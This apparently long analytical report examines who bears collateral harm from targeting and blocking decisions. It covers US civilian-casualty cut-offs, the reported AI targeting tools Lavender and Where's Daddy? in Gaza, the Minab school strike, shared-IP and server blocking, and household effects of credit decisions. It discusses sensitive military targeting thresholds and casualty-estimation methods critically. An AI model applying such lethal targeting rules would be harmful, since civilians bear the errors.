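Defense Daily traced the NCV to the first day of the war in Afghanistan, 7 October 2001. Peter Gersten, a retired Air Force officer who was running drone operations at the time, said his team found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar walking to his car. A military lawyer stopped the strike because four unidentified people were with him, though Gersten was sure they were bodyguards. Omar drove away. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the region, later held a conference to agree on numbers in advance.

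By this account, the cut-off began as a way to let a commander act without an argument, and only later came to look like a protection for civilians. It was 30 in Iraq in 2003. During much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, though Gersten said it would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden. The cut-off therefore also reflected a judgement of each target's worth.

It is less clear how much the cut-off restrained anyone. Gersten recalled that when he woke General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for an NCV of 15, Austin told him every time to use his own judgement. If other officers had the same experience, the cut-off made senior commanders aware of risky strikes without stopping many. But this is one man's recollection, and it leaves out any requests that officers never made because they expected a refusal.

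The Pentagon dropped the NCV in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that the department had not found such values "either effective or useful". Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch replied that, without such a number, nothing forces commanders to discuss what harm is acceptable. Chris Woods of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, said that a lower NCV led to better outcomes for civilians. But David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, said that the zero standard went well beyond what international law requires and prolonged the war, which gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

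Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official, had a more basic complaint. He said that the military did not compare its forecasts with actual deaths, and that his own team had relied on old census figures for Iraq in 2003. If an estimate is bad, a cut-off will refer the wrong decisions to somebody more senior. But removing the cut-off only ends the automatic referral, and the commander still has to use the same bad estimate.

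CJCSI 3160.01C, the edition that dropped the NCV, is classified, and a further edition dates from 2021. It is not clear whether any rule in force in 2026 has restored a numerical trigger, so we can't tell from the 2015 text who must approve a strike with a high estimate today.

### Lavender and the family home

Israeli intelligence officers said that in Gaza, software supplied all three parts of the decision: who the target was, when he was at home and how many people were with him. Six officers who had served in the war spoke anonymously to +972 Magazine and its sister publication Local Call for their joint investigation, *‘Lavender’* (2024).

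Lavender gave almost every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100. The software learned the characteristics of known members of the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and looked for them in everyone else. At its peak, it marked about 37,000 people. The officers said the army approved sweeping use of Lavender's lists after checking several hundred marked people by hand and finding about 90% correctly identified. After that, the officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each junior suspect, mainly to confirm that he was a man.

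The 10% error rate corresponds to a precision of 90%. If it held for all 37,000, about 3,700 of them were wrongly marked. But it might not have held. One officer, whom the report calls B., said that on days without enough targets the army attacked at a lower threshold, which would normally reduce precision. Another source said that the training data included civil defence workers, so it was unclear what counted as a correct result. In B.'s account, the army moved the threshold because of the demand for more targets, not because of the consequences of acting or holding back.

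A tool called Where's Daddy? alerted officers when a marked person came home. The officers told +972 Magazine that the army preferred to strike suspects at home because they were easier to find there. One officer, A., described a typical calculation of one Hamas member and ten civilians. As an illustration, if 90% of suspects were correctly identified, 100 such strikes would endanger 1,000 bystanders, 900 of them in houses with a correctly identified suspect.

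Three sources said the army used cheaper, unguided bombs against junior suspects because it did not want to spend expensive ones on them. Killing a junior member brings a smaller military benefit, so the threshold formula would allow less harm to others. By this account, however, the army made more destructive attacks because the targets were less valuable.

The sources said officers could kill up to 15 or up to 20 civilians alongside each junior suspect. B. said the limit fell to five after the first week and later rose again. A. said officers needed no special permission for 20, but Gersten had to call his superiors when he wanted a limit of 15, although he says they never refused.

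### Estimating who was inside

A limit of 15 or 20 means little if nobody knows how many people are in the house. According to +972 Magazine, the software estimated that number from the building's size and its pre-war list of residents, then reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood's population that had supposedly left. If half were thought to have left, a house with ten people was counted as having five. To save time, the army did not check individual houses as it had in earlier wars. One source described bombing a house without knowing that several families were hiding there together.

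The method can miscount every house on a street even when its total for the street is correct. Suppose that ten houses each had ten residents, and that five families left together and five stayed. The software would count five people in each house, for a correct total of 50, though each house really contained either ten people or none. Where's Daddy? would make this error worse, because a man who sleeps at home is more likely to have a family that stayed. The strikes would fall mainly on full houses, where the estimate was half the true number, and a limit of five would allow every strike.

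The bias is predictable, although some families will not fit this pattern, since a man may return to an empty house. The army would need an estimate for houses that suspects had just entered, but by this account it used an average for the whole neighbourhood.

The delay between locating a suspect and bombing his house could cause another error. One source said that a suspect was at home at 8 p.m. and the air force bombed the house at 3 a.m., after he had moved his family elsewhere. Two other families with children were in the building. Three sources had seen a strike on a house that the suspect had already left. The error in such a case was about whether the strike would reach the suspect. It doesn't fit neatly under misclassification, because the judgement about him may have been correct.

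### How far the Gaza figures can be trusted

The IDF, the Israeli military, rejects this account. In its response to the Guardian, which had also received the officers' testimony, it denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether a person is one. It described the system in question as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people eligible for attack. It said analysts verify each target independently, commanders assess the expected civilian harm for each strike, and it gives no standing approval to attack a category of people. It also rejected "outright" any claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes.

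+972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military data science centre described a system that rated people by their similarity to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set a threshold for attack. This is hard to reconcile with the denial that any system tries to predict who is a militant. But he also stressed that people made the final decisions, which is the military's main point.

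The dispute may therefore be less about the software than about how officers used its results. An analyst could review a match from a ranked database carefully or spend only 20 seconds checking it. *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, adds that such a classifier is only as informative as the attributes its makers choose. If they choose loosely, a match is weak evidence that the person is a lawful target.

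The dates in the officers' testimony are also hard to reconcile. Some said the army approved automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war. Another, E., said the mass bombing of junior suspects stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. If both are right, the two practices hardly overlapped. But A. remembered the limit of 20 as the policy for most of his time in the operations room. The officers may have served in different units or periods, so their figures should not be read as one set of rules that applied throughout.

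Widespread coverage adds little confirmation. Fortune, for example, was summarising the same investigation. The reason to believe the main outline is that six people with first-hand experience described the same sequence, and some of them defended it. Exact figures, such as the limit of 15 or 20, come from only one or two people each. Records of how long analysts spent on each case and what estimate they saw would help settle the matter more than further anonymous interviews.

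### Minab: when the building is the mistake

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), published by Iran's state broadcaster, Press TV, reports that 168 civilians were killed. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children, and notes that other reports range from 150 to 175.

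Erfan's newsletter is openly hostile to the Trump administration, but its account of the causes comes from a Bloomberg investigation. The investigation cited officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, who reportedly blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and too much reliance on AI.

If that is correct, the error in Minab was misclassifying the building itself, and knowing what it was would have been enough to spare everyone in it. In the Jabalya strike, by the Israeli military's account, the commander was there, and the people around him died as well. Knowing more about the surroundings might have saved them.

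A collateral damage estimate gives little protection against mistaking a civilian building for a military one. Under the 2015 method, analysts look for civilians around a military target, and look inside it only if they know that it also has a civilian use or holds human shields. If they believe that a school is purely a military building, they don't count its pupils, and the estimate can be low even when they do every step correctly. Target identification, the no-strike list and the limit on the age of imagery come earlier and could catch the mistake. It is not known whether the imagery of Minab broke the limit then in force, or whether the current edition still has the 90-day rule.

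The Pentagon has been slow to explain the strike on a school in Iran. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that an investigation had begun in March and that investigators had interviewed service members, but that the findings had not been released. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were calling for their release. The Pentagon had still not published the findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Palantir, whose AI-enabled Maven targeting system American forces used in the war, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

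There is still no official public account of why the school became a target, what part software played, or what harm anyone estimated beforehand. The evidence therefore does not establish that AI chose the school.

### When the target is also a service

Some targets serve both soldiers and civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call these *dual-use* and give examples such as national power and fuel infrastructure, communications networks and public utilities. A commander decides whether one of these has become a valid military target. If it has, the civilians inside still count as civilians, and the analyst must go to level 5 even if nothing else stands nearby.

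This rule protects the staff of a power station, but attacking the station also affects everyone who depends on its electricity. Suppose a station has 30 workers by day and three at night, and supplies a hospital, a water-pumping plant and 200,000 homes. The level 5 calculation would favour a night attack, with an estimate of three casualties. The estimate would be the same if the station supplied nobody, because the formula uses only the affected floor area, the density of people there and the casualty factor.

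The method includes some distant effects from physical hazards that spread from the damaged site. Analysts must consider whether an attack could release toxic material or cause flooding, and specialist agencies then estimate the casualties, which go into the total. The casualty worksheet has no line for people harmed by the loss of power or clean water, such as a patient whose ventilator stops or a family that drinks unsafe water after the pumps fail.

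Physical distance is a poor guide to these effects, as it was with the subscribers who shared an IP address. The Joint Chiefs write in their guidance on cyber operations that a thousand miles may matter less than the number of links to the next system, and that networks shared by soldiers and civilians create a risk of cascading effects. But in 2015 the American forces had no common method for estimating such effects, and the guidance told commands to develop their own around the same five questions.

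To make such an estimate, planners would need to find out who uses the service, for what, how long they can manage without it and what backup they have, instead of drawing a circle around the target. The duration of the damage matters as much as its extent. A hospital with two days of generator fuel may get through a one-day power cut unharmed but lose patients in a week-long one, even if the attack hits the same target. Planners may not know these details, but leaving them out amounts to assuming that losing the service harms nobody.

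### Can AI reduce civilian harm?

In a statement carried by the NZ Herald, the Israeli military argued that better compilation of information makes targeting more accurate, and that its tools had, "if anything", minimised collateral damage. There are sound reasons to think that software could reduce collateral damage, and some of them follow from the weaknesses of the American method.

Estimates of civilian harm leave out unknown passers-by, since an analyst can't predict that a child will walk down the street in an hour. A model watching live video could detect the child entering the hazard area and warn the crew in time to delay the attack. It would only have to detect people, which is much easier than judging whether they are combatants. A false alarm would usually just cause a delay. It would be more dangerous if a crew took the absence of a warning as proof that the area was empty. A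 camera over the street would not have found the civilians inside the building in Mosul, for example.

Software could also improve the count of people indoors. Garlasco told Defense Daily that he was working with a university on using combined mobile phone data to show when people were in an area. This would replace a table of typical densities with something closer to observation. Israel used phone data to follow the evacuation of northern Gaza, but Human Rights Watch questions whether locations worked out from cell towers are accurate enough for military decisions. Dead batteries and failed networks, both common in war, can also make a full house look empty.

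A third use is to check the target list. A model could compare an old database entry with recent images and flag a building that now has a playground so that a person can examine it. At Minab, where the reported faults included outdated imagery, such a check might have mattered more than any improvement in the collateral damage estimate. But those faults also included too much reliance on AI, and a check helps only if someone has the time and authority to act on it.

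The main argument against expecting less harm is that faster targeting allows more strikes. If a tool halves the civilian deaths in each strike but lets an army carry out three times as many strikes, total deaths rise by half. One of the officers who spoke to +972 Magazine said that if a strike did not go ahead, there were always another 36,000 targets waiting. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the evidence points to AI being used more for speed than for accuracy. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told the NZ Herald that faster targeting, doubtful accuracy and a greater tolerance for civilian casualties had together produced a higher death toll.

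Feldstein's last factor is a policy, so better estimates cannot correct it. If officers may kill up to 15 civilians with each junior suspect, a perfect count will prevent a strike on a house with 16 civilians but still allow one on a house with 15. Better information about the footprint reduces harm only when the rule is strict enough for that information to change the decision.

The officers told +972 Magazine that in earlier wars, intelligence staff checked after a strike whether the target was dead and how many civilians had died with him. They said that in this war the army dropped that check for junior suspects to save time. If they are right, the Israeli claim of reduced harm also cannot be tested on the strikes that caused the most concern.

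## Who loses access when an account, address or server is blocked?

A website owner who blocks an internet address can't see who else uses it, whereas a military analyst can at least study the buildings around a target before a strike. Researchers have started to measure how many people these blocks affect, and they find that a block often cuts off only the suspect but sometimes cuts off thousands of people.

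### One address, hundreds of homes

A home router gives each device a private address that works only inside the home. When a laptop contacts a website, the router replaces the private address with the home's public one, records which device sent the request, and passes the reply back. With carrier-grade translation, the internet provider repeats this step, giving many homes the same public address and tracking which connection belongs to which home. A website that identifies visitors by address therefore can't tell these homes apart, although the provider can.

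Blocking an IP address makes sense only if one person is using it. Cloudflare's *Multi-User IP Address Detection* (2021) compares this assumption with how people treat phone numbers, which they can reasonably block after several spam calls. But an IP address is more like a postal address, which a whole apartment building may share. Giotsas and Fayed note that Ofcom, the British communications regulator, warned in 2015 that blocking a shared address as a source of spam could affect "an entire subscriber base".

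### A second classifier, for the footprint

Cloudflare already had models to predict whether a request came from a bot. Giotsas and Fayed built another to predict whether many people use the address it came from.

For *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues first needed addresses they already knew to be shared or unshared, which a web request does not reveal. They used traceroutes, tests that list the machines a message passes through, from more than 9,000 measurement devices around the world. If an address from the range reserved for carrier translation appears between the home router and the public internet, the provider is probably sharing addresses. They also searched naming and registration records for labels such as "cgnat", and collected the addresses of virtual private networks (VPNs) and proxies, which put many people behind one address by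 relaying their traffic. They ended up with 215,770 shared carrier addresses, 179,448 VPN and proxy addresses, and 878,560 addresses that large groups do not share.

The model measures how varied the activity from an address is, including the mix of browsers, the timing of connections and the range of sites visited. Variety is a better clue than volume because a single scanning program can send a huge number of nearly identical requests. The model also uses data from the surrounding block of 256 addresses, since carriers tend to share addresses in large blocks while VPN addresses are more scattered.

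The model was 98% accurate on test data from blocks it had not seen in training, whereas labelling every address "not shared" would have been about 69% accurate on the full dataset. On independent data from proxies and a mobile provider, the model was 96% accurate. Most of its errors were VPN or proxy addresses misclassified as carrier addresses because ordinary households used neighbouring addresses. The labels are a weaker point because they come from carriers that leave traces in public records, and carriers that leave none may behave differently.

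By sorting the addresses, Giotsas and Fayed could also see why the average proportion of bot traffic is about half as high on shared addresses as on unshared ones, while the median is almost the same. An unshared address tends to carry either people or bots, and the ones that carry nothing but bots raise the average. Bots make up less than 15% of the traffic on most shared addresses, because the requests of so many people dilute those of any one bot. Blocking a shared address with 10% bot traffic turns away nine legitimate requests for every automated one.

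Giotsas and colleagues add that a shared address sends about 16 times as many requests as an unshared one, which supports the explanation that website owners rate-limit shared addresses three times as often because of their request volume. The threefold figure is a rate per address, so if limits fell evenly on shared addresses, a subscriber using one would also be three times as likely to be limited as a household with its own address, but each limit would affect hundreds of homes at once.

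An operator should respond differently to the same bot score if it knows the address is shared. In 2021 Cloudflare announced that it would raise the rate limit for addresses it had identified as shared. A site that normally allows 100 requests a minute, for example, might allow 500 from a shared address. A bot using that address could then send more requests too, which is presumably why Cloudflare said it would raise the limit only conservatively.

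This classifier still gives only a crude estimate of the footprint, because it sorts addresses into types and doesn't count the people behind them. A cap of 500 could be generous for an address shared by 50 subscribers but far too low for one shared by 2,000. Giotsas and colleagues also argue that people behind carrier translation deserve particular care because they didn't choose it, whereas VPN users usually did. That is a reason to treat the two groups differently, but a VPN user who has done nothing wrong is still a bystander when a site blocks the VPN.

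### Why the burden falls most on Africa and South Asia

Organisations in North America and Europe received the largest allocations of IPv4 addresses decades ago, before most Africans and South Asians were online. Providers that grew later had fewer addresses for more customers. Many of those customers connect through mobile networks, which commonly use carrier translation. Giotsas and Fayed found the most users per address in large parts of Africa and South Asia. Africa also had far more distinct browsers and apps behind each shared address than other regions, so blocking a typical address there probably affects more people.

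Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) measured sharing without labels in *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*. They used hourly request counts from a large content delivery network, a company that serves websites from computers near their visitors. One household's traffic is erratic, but the combined traffic of a hundred households rises and falls smoothly over the day, so they flagged addresses whose traffic followed such a curve. When they merged the traffic of single-household connections in five countries, they needed between 45 and 160 connections to produce a smooth enough curve. A flagged address therefore generally serves at least 50 to 100 subscribers.

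Only 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses met this test, but they sent 41.1% of all IPv4 requests. Blocking an address at random would therefore seldom affect many people, but operators tend to act on busy addresses, which are much more likely to be shared.

In Asia, Africa and South America, about half of the IPv4 traffic from internet providers came from these heavily shared addresses, compared with 29% in North America, 23% in Europe and 20% in Oceania. In Somalia, the figure for all traffic was 97%. The long-term remedy is the newer IPv6, which has enough addresses for every subscriber to have one. But less than 20% of the heavily shared traffic in Africa came from customers who also had IPv6, compared with about half worldwide. Sharing also grew from 36% of IPv4 traffic in January 2024 to 45% in October 2025.

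Neither team published rate limits by country, so the unequal burden is an inference from two findings: websites limit shared addresses more often, and people in poorer regions are more likely to share an address. The inference holds if website owners apply roughly the same rules everywhere. If they are stricter with foreign traffic, the gap between regions is wider.

Internet providers could solve the problem more directly by saying which addresses they share. A technical standard published in May 2026 gives them a way to do so, though Hsu and colleagues say it is unclear how many will use it.

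### Blocklists and the next person to get the address

Many providers also regularly reassign addresses from one customer to another, and some do so daily, so a person may get an address that a spammer used the day before.

In *Quantifying the Impact of Blocklisting in the Age of Address Reuse* (2020), Ramanathan, Hossain and colleagues looked for both kinds of reuse in 151 public blocklists. To find addresses with simultaneous users, they sent messages through BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and checked whether two or more users replied from the same address. To find reassigned addresses, they used measurement devices whose addresses changed at least once a day on average. About 60% of the lists included at least one address with simultaneous users, and 53% included at least one reassigned address.

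Their worst case, 78 users shut out for as long as 44 days, is not typical. At 68.5% of the shared addresses they detected only two users, and at 97.8% fewer than ten. The user counts are minimums because the method counts only people who were using BitTorrent at the same moment, and the 44 days is a minimum because the observation period was only that long. On average, the lists dropped reassigned addresses after three days and shared ones after ten. Even within three days, an address that is reassigned daily may have passed through several customers.

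The researchers also surveyed 65 network operators. Of these, 85% used blocklists and 59% used them to block traffic without any further check. Among the 34 who answered questions about reuse, 56% said carrier translation made the lists inaccurate and 76% said reassignment did. Many operators evidently use the lists despite knowing about these inaccuracies.

For a denial-of-service attack, in which a flood of traffic overwhelms a site, the researchers advise blocking every listed address and accepting the harm to bystanders. For spam, they recommend a gentler response called *greylisting*, in which a mail server temporarily turns away a suspicious message and accepts it if the sender tries again. Ordinary mail servers retry automatically, while many spam programs do not, so an innocent sender's message is usually only delayed.

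### Football streams and lawful websites

Websites can also share an address, and one address may host thousands of them. Blocking that address affects the people who run those sites and everyone who wants to visit them, as happened in Austria in 2022.

Spain now blocks shared internet addresses every football weekend. In December 2024, a court granted an order to LaLiga, the country's top football league, and Telefónica Audiovisual Digital, which broadcasts its matches. Internet providers must block addresses linked to pirate streams during matches (Van der Sar, *Spain's Constitutional Court Won't Hear Challenge to LaLiga's Piracy IP Blocks*). The lists regularly include Cloudflare addresses that many unrelated sites use. A study by OONI, a group that monitors internet censorship, found that the blocks had taken down more than 500,000 legitimate sites, including those of Amnesty and Greenpeace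 (Stan, 2026, *Spain's LALIGA blocks knocked out 500,000+ websites*).

Camiña (2026), in *¿Tienes problemas de conexión cuando hay partido?*, reported in September that the blocks had resumed with the new season. In October, Bustos (2026), in *LaLiga bloquea durante 115 horas un negocio en Alicante*, described a consultant who had lost access to his business for 115 hours. A month later, the order affected the corporate group that had helped to obtain it. Van der Sar, in *Movistar Blocks Its Own Support Forum Under LaLiga Anti-Piracy Order*, reports that customers of several providers could not reach the official help forum of Movistar, Telefónica's internet service. LaLiga says the measures work as intended.

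Spain's Constitutional Court has not weighed these effects. In early December 2026 it declined to hear appeals from Cloudflare and RootedCON, a cybersecurity association, without ruling on the merits, according to ADSLZone's *El Constitucional se pronuncia sobre los bloqueos de LaLiga* (2026).

In Italy, the communications regulator, AGCOM, issues blocking orders through a platform called Piracy Shield. A copyright holder submits an address or a domain name (the name people type to reach a site), and internet providers must block it within 30 minutes. Neither the regulator nor the provider checks the request first. *90th Minute*, by Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues, reports that in February 2024, less than a month after the launch, blocking one Cloudflare address made more than 40,000 websites unreachable from Italy. At the time, the platform had no procedure for undoing a mistake.

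AGCOM does not publish its list, so the researchers worked from a leaked copy, which they checked against two public lookup tools. By June 2025 the list held 10,918 addresses, 98.6% of them still blocked. The blocks affected hundreds of legitimate websites. Techdirt's *Italy’s Piracy Shield Is Just As Big A Disaster As Everyone Predicted* mentions a car mechanic, an accountant, a nunnery and 19 Albanian websites that shared one address. Many of the blocked addresses appeared to be leased, so a block can continue after the pirate's lease ends and affect the next person to lease the address. Owners can now ask AGCOM to lift a block, but without a public list they may not realise there is one.

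Most addresses host far fewer sites than these. *The Web is Still Small After More Than a Decade* (2020) found that, among the addresses on several security blocklists for which it had data, almost half hosted only one domain and fewer than 10% hosted more than 100. So most address blocks probably cut off few lawful sites, while a small number cut off thousands. An operator who looked only at typical blocks would miss nearly all of the damage. Checking for very crowded addresses, such as Cloudflare's, before blocking would prevent much of it, even without an exact count of the sites on each.

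### When one server blocks another

The *fediverse* is a network of independently run social media servers whose users can follow and reply to one another, much as people with different email providers can exchange messages. The servers run software such as Mastodon and Pleroma. An administrator who objects to another server can block it, which cuts off every account there from every account on the administrator's own server. People on the blocked server keep their accounts and can still talk to everyone else, so they lose less than someone whose account a company closes.

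Such blocks are common. In *On the Effects of Decentralized Moderation on Network Robustness and Information Diffusion*, Arregui-García, La Cava and colleagues (2026) counted 932 servers that blocked 4,848 others over a year.

Hassan, Raman and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Content Moderation in the Decentralised Web*, studied how many people on blocked servers had posted harmful material. They collected public posts from 1,620 users of blocked Pleroma servers and scored them with Perspective, a Google tool that estimates how likely people are to see a text as toxic, profane or sexually explicit. They classed a user as harmful if the user's posts averaged at least 0.8 out of 1 on any of these three measures. Only 4.2% of users met this standard, and the researchers describe the other 95.8% as collateral damage.

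That figure probably overstates how many users were innocent, because someone who posts one vicious threat among fifty harmless remarks still has a low average. About one post in twelve was harmful by the same cut-off. Those posts may have come from a few prolific offenders or many occasional ones, and we can't tell which from the averages. When the researchers lowered the cut-off to 0.5, the share of users counted as harmful rose to 13.6%, so a large majority still counted as harmless.

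Perspective also misses some of what administrators object to. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (2025) examined 169 Mastodon servers that gave reasons for their blocks and found that 70% cited spam, the most common reason, and 47% cited bots. Spam accounts can be polite, so Perspective may not flag them. The Pleroma study therefore supports the claim that many people on blocked servers had done nothing wrong, but not the exact figure of 95.8%. The study's main advance is to count users instead of servers, which an audit of such blocks would also need to do.

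### Accounts that other people depend on

Outside researchers can probe addresses and read public posts, but usually only the company that runs the service can see who relies on an account. The evidence about account bans therefore comes largely from public complaints, which can't show how often bystanders lose access.

These cases show that harm can spread when one service depends on another. According to Ed Andersen, YouTube suspended his channel from its partner programme because his Google payments account was frozen. Something similar could happen to a business that relies on one person's account. Suppose a bakery's page has a single administrator, and the social network closes her personal account over an unrelated argument. The page may stay online, but nobody at the bakery can edit it or answer customers.

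Suppose a company bans a man and closes every account that has used the same tablet or payment card as his, assuming they are all his. If one of them is his wife's, the company has misjudged her account, so she isn't a bystander in the sense used here. If the company closes only his account, but the family's photographs were stored there, she is a bystander. A more accurate way of matching accounts to people would help her only in the first case.

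Bans on whole organisations treat a company as a single user. The only explanation given for Anthropic's suspension of Belo's 60 employees was an apparent false positive, so outsiders can't tell whether the suspicion concerned one employee or the whole firm. This makes it hard to judge whether the ban needed to cover everyone. If only one person had seemed to break the rules, suspending that person would have left the other 59 working. But that would have achieved little if the firm itself had seemed to be directing the abuse, because another employee could carry on.

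### Do the reasons for wide blocks hold up?

The usual defence of a wide block is that a narrow one is easy to evade. A banned person can open another account, and a spammer can move to another address on the same network. This is a good reason when whoever runs the wider network or server tolerates the abuse. *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* reports one moderator's view that if a bad server were left unblocked, its users would be harassing people within months. An administrator who blocks such a server is judging how it is run, so blocking the whole server fits the judgement.

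The argument is much weaker for shared internet addresses, because the offender can often leave more easily than the bystanders can. Sommese and colleagues found signs that Italian streamers had moved to new addresses, while the lawful sites stayed and remained blocked. Subscribers whose carrier puts many customers behind one address can't just pick a new one either. Cloudflare has advised such subscribers to reset their device or contact their provider, but Ramanathan and colleagues point out that a clean address may be unobtainable or too expensive.

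Speed is another reason, and a serious one for live sport, because blocking a stream the next morning is useless. LaLiga estimates that it loses about €200 million a year to illegal streaming. But the need to act quickly doesn't explain why a block should still be there a year later. Piracy Shield could lift each block when the match ends and still block new streams just as quickly.

A time limit alone isn't enough. Spain's order applies only during matches, yet its blocks have taken down hundreds of thousands of sites. Sommese and colleagues suggest that France's blocks have drawn few complaints because they are temporary, but it may matter more that a French regulator verified each request before providers acted on it. France has since passed a bill to allow immediate blocking. An automatic check of how many sites use an address could take seconds, so even a 30-minute deadline leaves time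 for one.

Blocking by domain name usually affects fewer unrelated services than blocking by address, and Prado, who worked on the Italian study, recommends trying it first. In October 2024, however, a copyright holder asked for a block on a Google domain name that Google Drive and YouTube relied on, and Italians lost both services for several hours. Whoever approves a block still needs to find out what depends on the name.

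Deterrence is harder to test, but Colglazier, TeBlunthuis and Shaw (2024) tested it on the fediverse in *The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity*. They studied 214 server blocks and followed accounts that had previously replied to someone on the other side of the block, comparing each with a similar account that had not been through one. A typical account on a blocked server went from 24.9 posts a week to 19.6, a drop of 21%, while its counterpart was at 22.8. The researchers detected no drop in the toxicity of the posts.

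One plausible reason is that the software doesn't notify people on a blocked server or tell them whose behaviour caused the block, so they have little to learn from it. The result may not apply to the most notorious servers, because the researchers left out accounts that had gone through blocks on several different days. It also doesn't rule out that blocks deterred a few serious offenders, because their improvement might not show up in an average that includes many people who were never toxic.

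Accounts on the blocking servers showed no measurable loss of activity. Most of the harm is what economists call an externality, because the administrator blocks a server to protect one group of users and a different group becomes less active. An administrator who looks only at their own server will see little reason to choose a narrower restriction.

Some administrators have good reasons to block widely. Many are volunteers, and reviewing every account on a hostile server could exhaust them. One person interviewed for the 2025 study said a mistaken block was "not the end of the world", because people could get in touch and the administrator could reverse it. This argument is more convincing for a small social network than for a bank or an email provider. It also depends on bystanders finding out about the block and knowing whom to ask.

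Hassan and colleagues suggest several narrower measures, such as restricting individual users, removing only images and video, or adding a warning to posts. These work best when most of a server's members behave well and the administrator can identify those who don't. For web traffic, the equivalent is a challenge, a short test that people can pass and most bots can't. A challenge takes a visitor a few seconds, but the burden grows when many sites use the same blocklist. Ramanathan and colleagues describe someone who shared an address with a spammer and faced a test on every Cloudflare site they tried to visit.

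One moderator in the 2025 study asked to see, before blocking a server, how many of their own server's members follow people there. Servers already store this information. Showing it next to the "block" button would give the administrator a rough count of the local bystanders without a new classifier, though it would leave out the people on the blocked server.

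## Who bears a credit or benefit decision made about one person in a household?

Families usually share the consequences of a credit decision about one member. Suppose a mother applies for a loan to replace the car she drives to work, and the lender refuses after scoring her income, debts and payment history. Her partner may then have to pay for repairs to the old car, and their children may miss activities they can't reach without it. If the lender approves the loan, only she owes the debt, but the repayments come out of the same budget as the family's rent and food. A low limit on her credit card can also affect everyone if the family relies on it in an expensive month.

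A credit score leaves out most of a decision's effects on the applicant's household. The US Federal Reserve Board's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2003) requires developers of a statistically sound scoring system to design it around the lender's legitimate business interests, such as minimising bad debts. Lenders may ask how many dependents an applicant has and how old they are, but they use the answer mainly to estimate living costs. An applicant with three children has less left for repayments than a childless applicant on the same income. Counting dependents can therefore make a refusal more likely, even though the refusal would affect more people. Refusing may still be the right decision, because a loan that a parent can't repay would hurt the children too.

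### Where Regulation B draws the line

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans lenders from discriminating by sex, marital status, race and several other characteristics. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issues the version that covers most lenders. The Federal Reserve Board has a parallel version with nearly the same rules on households.

An *applicant* is anyone who requests or has received credit, or who is or may become contractually liable for it. If a husband shares his wife's budget but has signed nothing, he and their children are bystanders to her loan, not applicants. Guarantors, who promise to pay if the borrower doesn't, count as applicants only for the rules about signatures. The Department of Justice told the Supreme Court that regulators had treated guarantors as applicants for certain purposes since 1985. In *Hawkins v. Community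 Bank of Raymore* (2016), the justices split 4–4 on whether regulators could do this, which left the question open nationally.

A *joint applicant* applies for shared credit at the same time as the other applicant. When they apply, the couple must show that they intend to do so jointly, and a lender can't infer this from a joint financial statement or later signatures on the loan agreement. The lender must judge married and unmarried couples by the same standards.

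The CFPB's *§ 1002.7 Rules concerning extensions of credit* bars a lender from demanding a signature from a spouse or anyone else if the applicant qualifies alone. If the applicant doesn't qualify alone, the lender can ask for a cosigner but can't insist that it be the spouse. The lender may require the spouse's signature if the applicant relies on the spouse's income, or if state law requires it for the lender to reach jointly owned property after a default. In the property case, the spouse normally signs only the document that gives the lender access to the property, not a promise to repay. The rules are looser for lenders in community property states, where spouses jointly own much of what either of them earns.

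A partner's credit history can also affect the decision. The CFPB requires lenders that consider credit history to include accounts that both spouses use or are liable for. If the applicant asks, they must also consider an account in the name of a spouse or former spouse that she can show accurately reflects her own creditworthiness, such as a husband's card whose bill she always paid. She can also offer evidence that a bad record on a shared account doesn't reflect how she handles money.

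A lender that refuses credit must notify the applicant within 30 days of receiving the completed application, and either give specific reasons or explain how to get them. A partner who didn't apply gets no notice, and when several people apply together, the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires notice to only one of them, who must be the primary applicant if there clearly is one.

These rules mainly protect a person's ability to borrow without her family's backing. If she divorces, for example, a lender can't close her account for that reason alone. It can require a new application if it relied on her husband's income and hers may now be too low, but she keeps full access in the meantime. The rules also make it harder for a lender to learn who else its decision will affect, because it may ask about a spouse only in certain cases, such as when he will use the account, will be liable for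 it, or has income or property that supports the application.

### Whose income counts as the applicant's?

Regulators have disagreed about whether credit card issuers should consider only a customer's own income or also count money that a partner shares. The Credit Card Act of 2009 required issuers to consider a customer's ability to pay. Congress required an "independent" means of repayment only for customers under 21 without a cosigner, and the Federal Reserve Board kept this distinction in its first rule, in 2010.

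From October 2011, the Board required every credit card applicant to have independent income. Issuers had been asking applicants for their "household income", and the Board objected to granting credit based on the earnings of people who had no duty to pay the bill. It expected that people who didn't work outside the home would still get cards if issuers simply asked for their "income".

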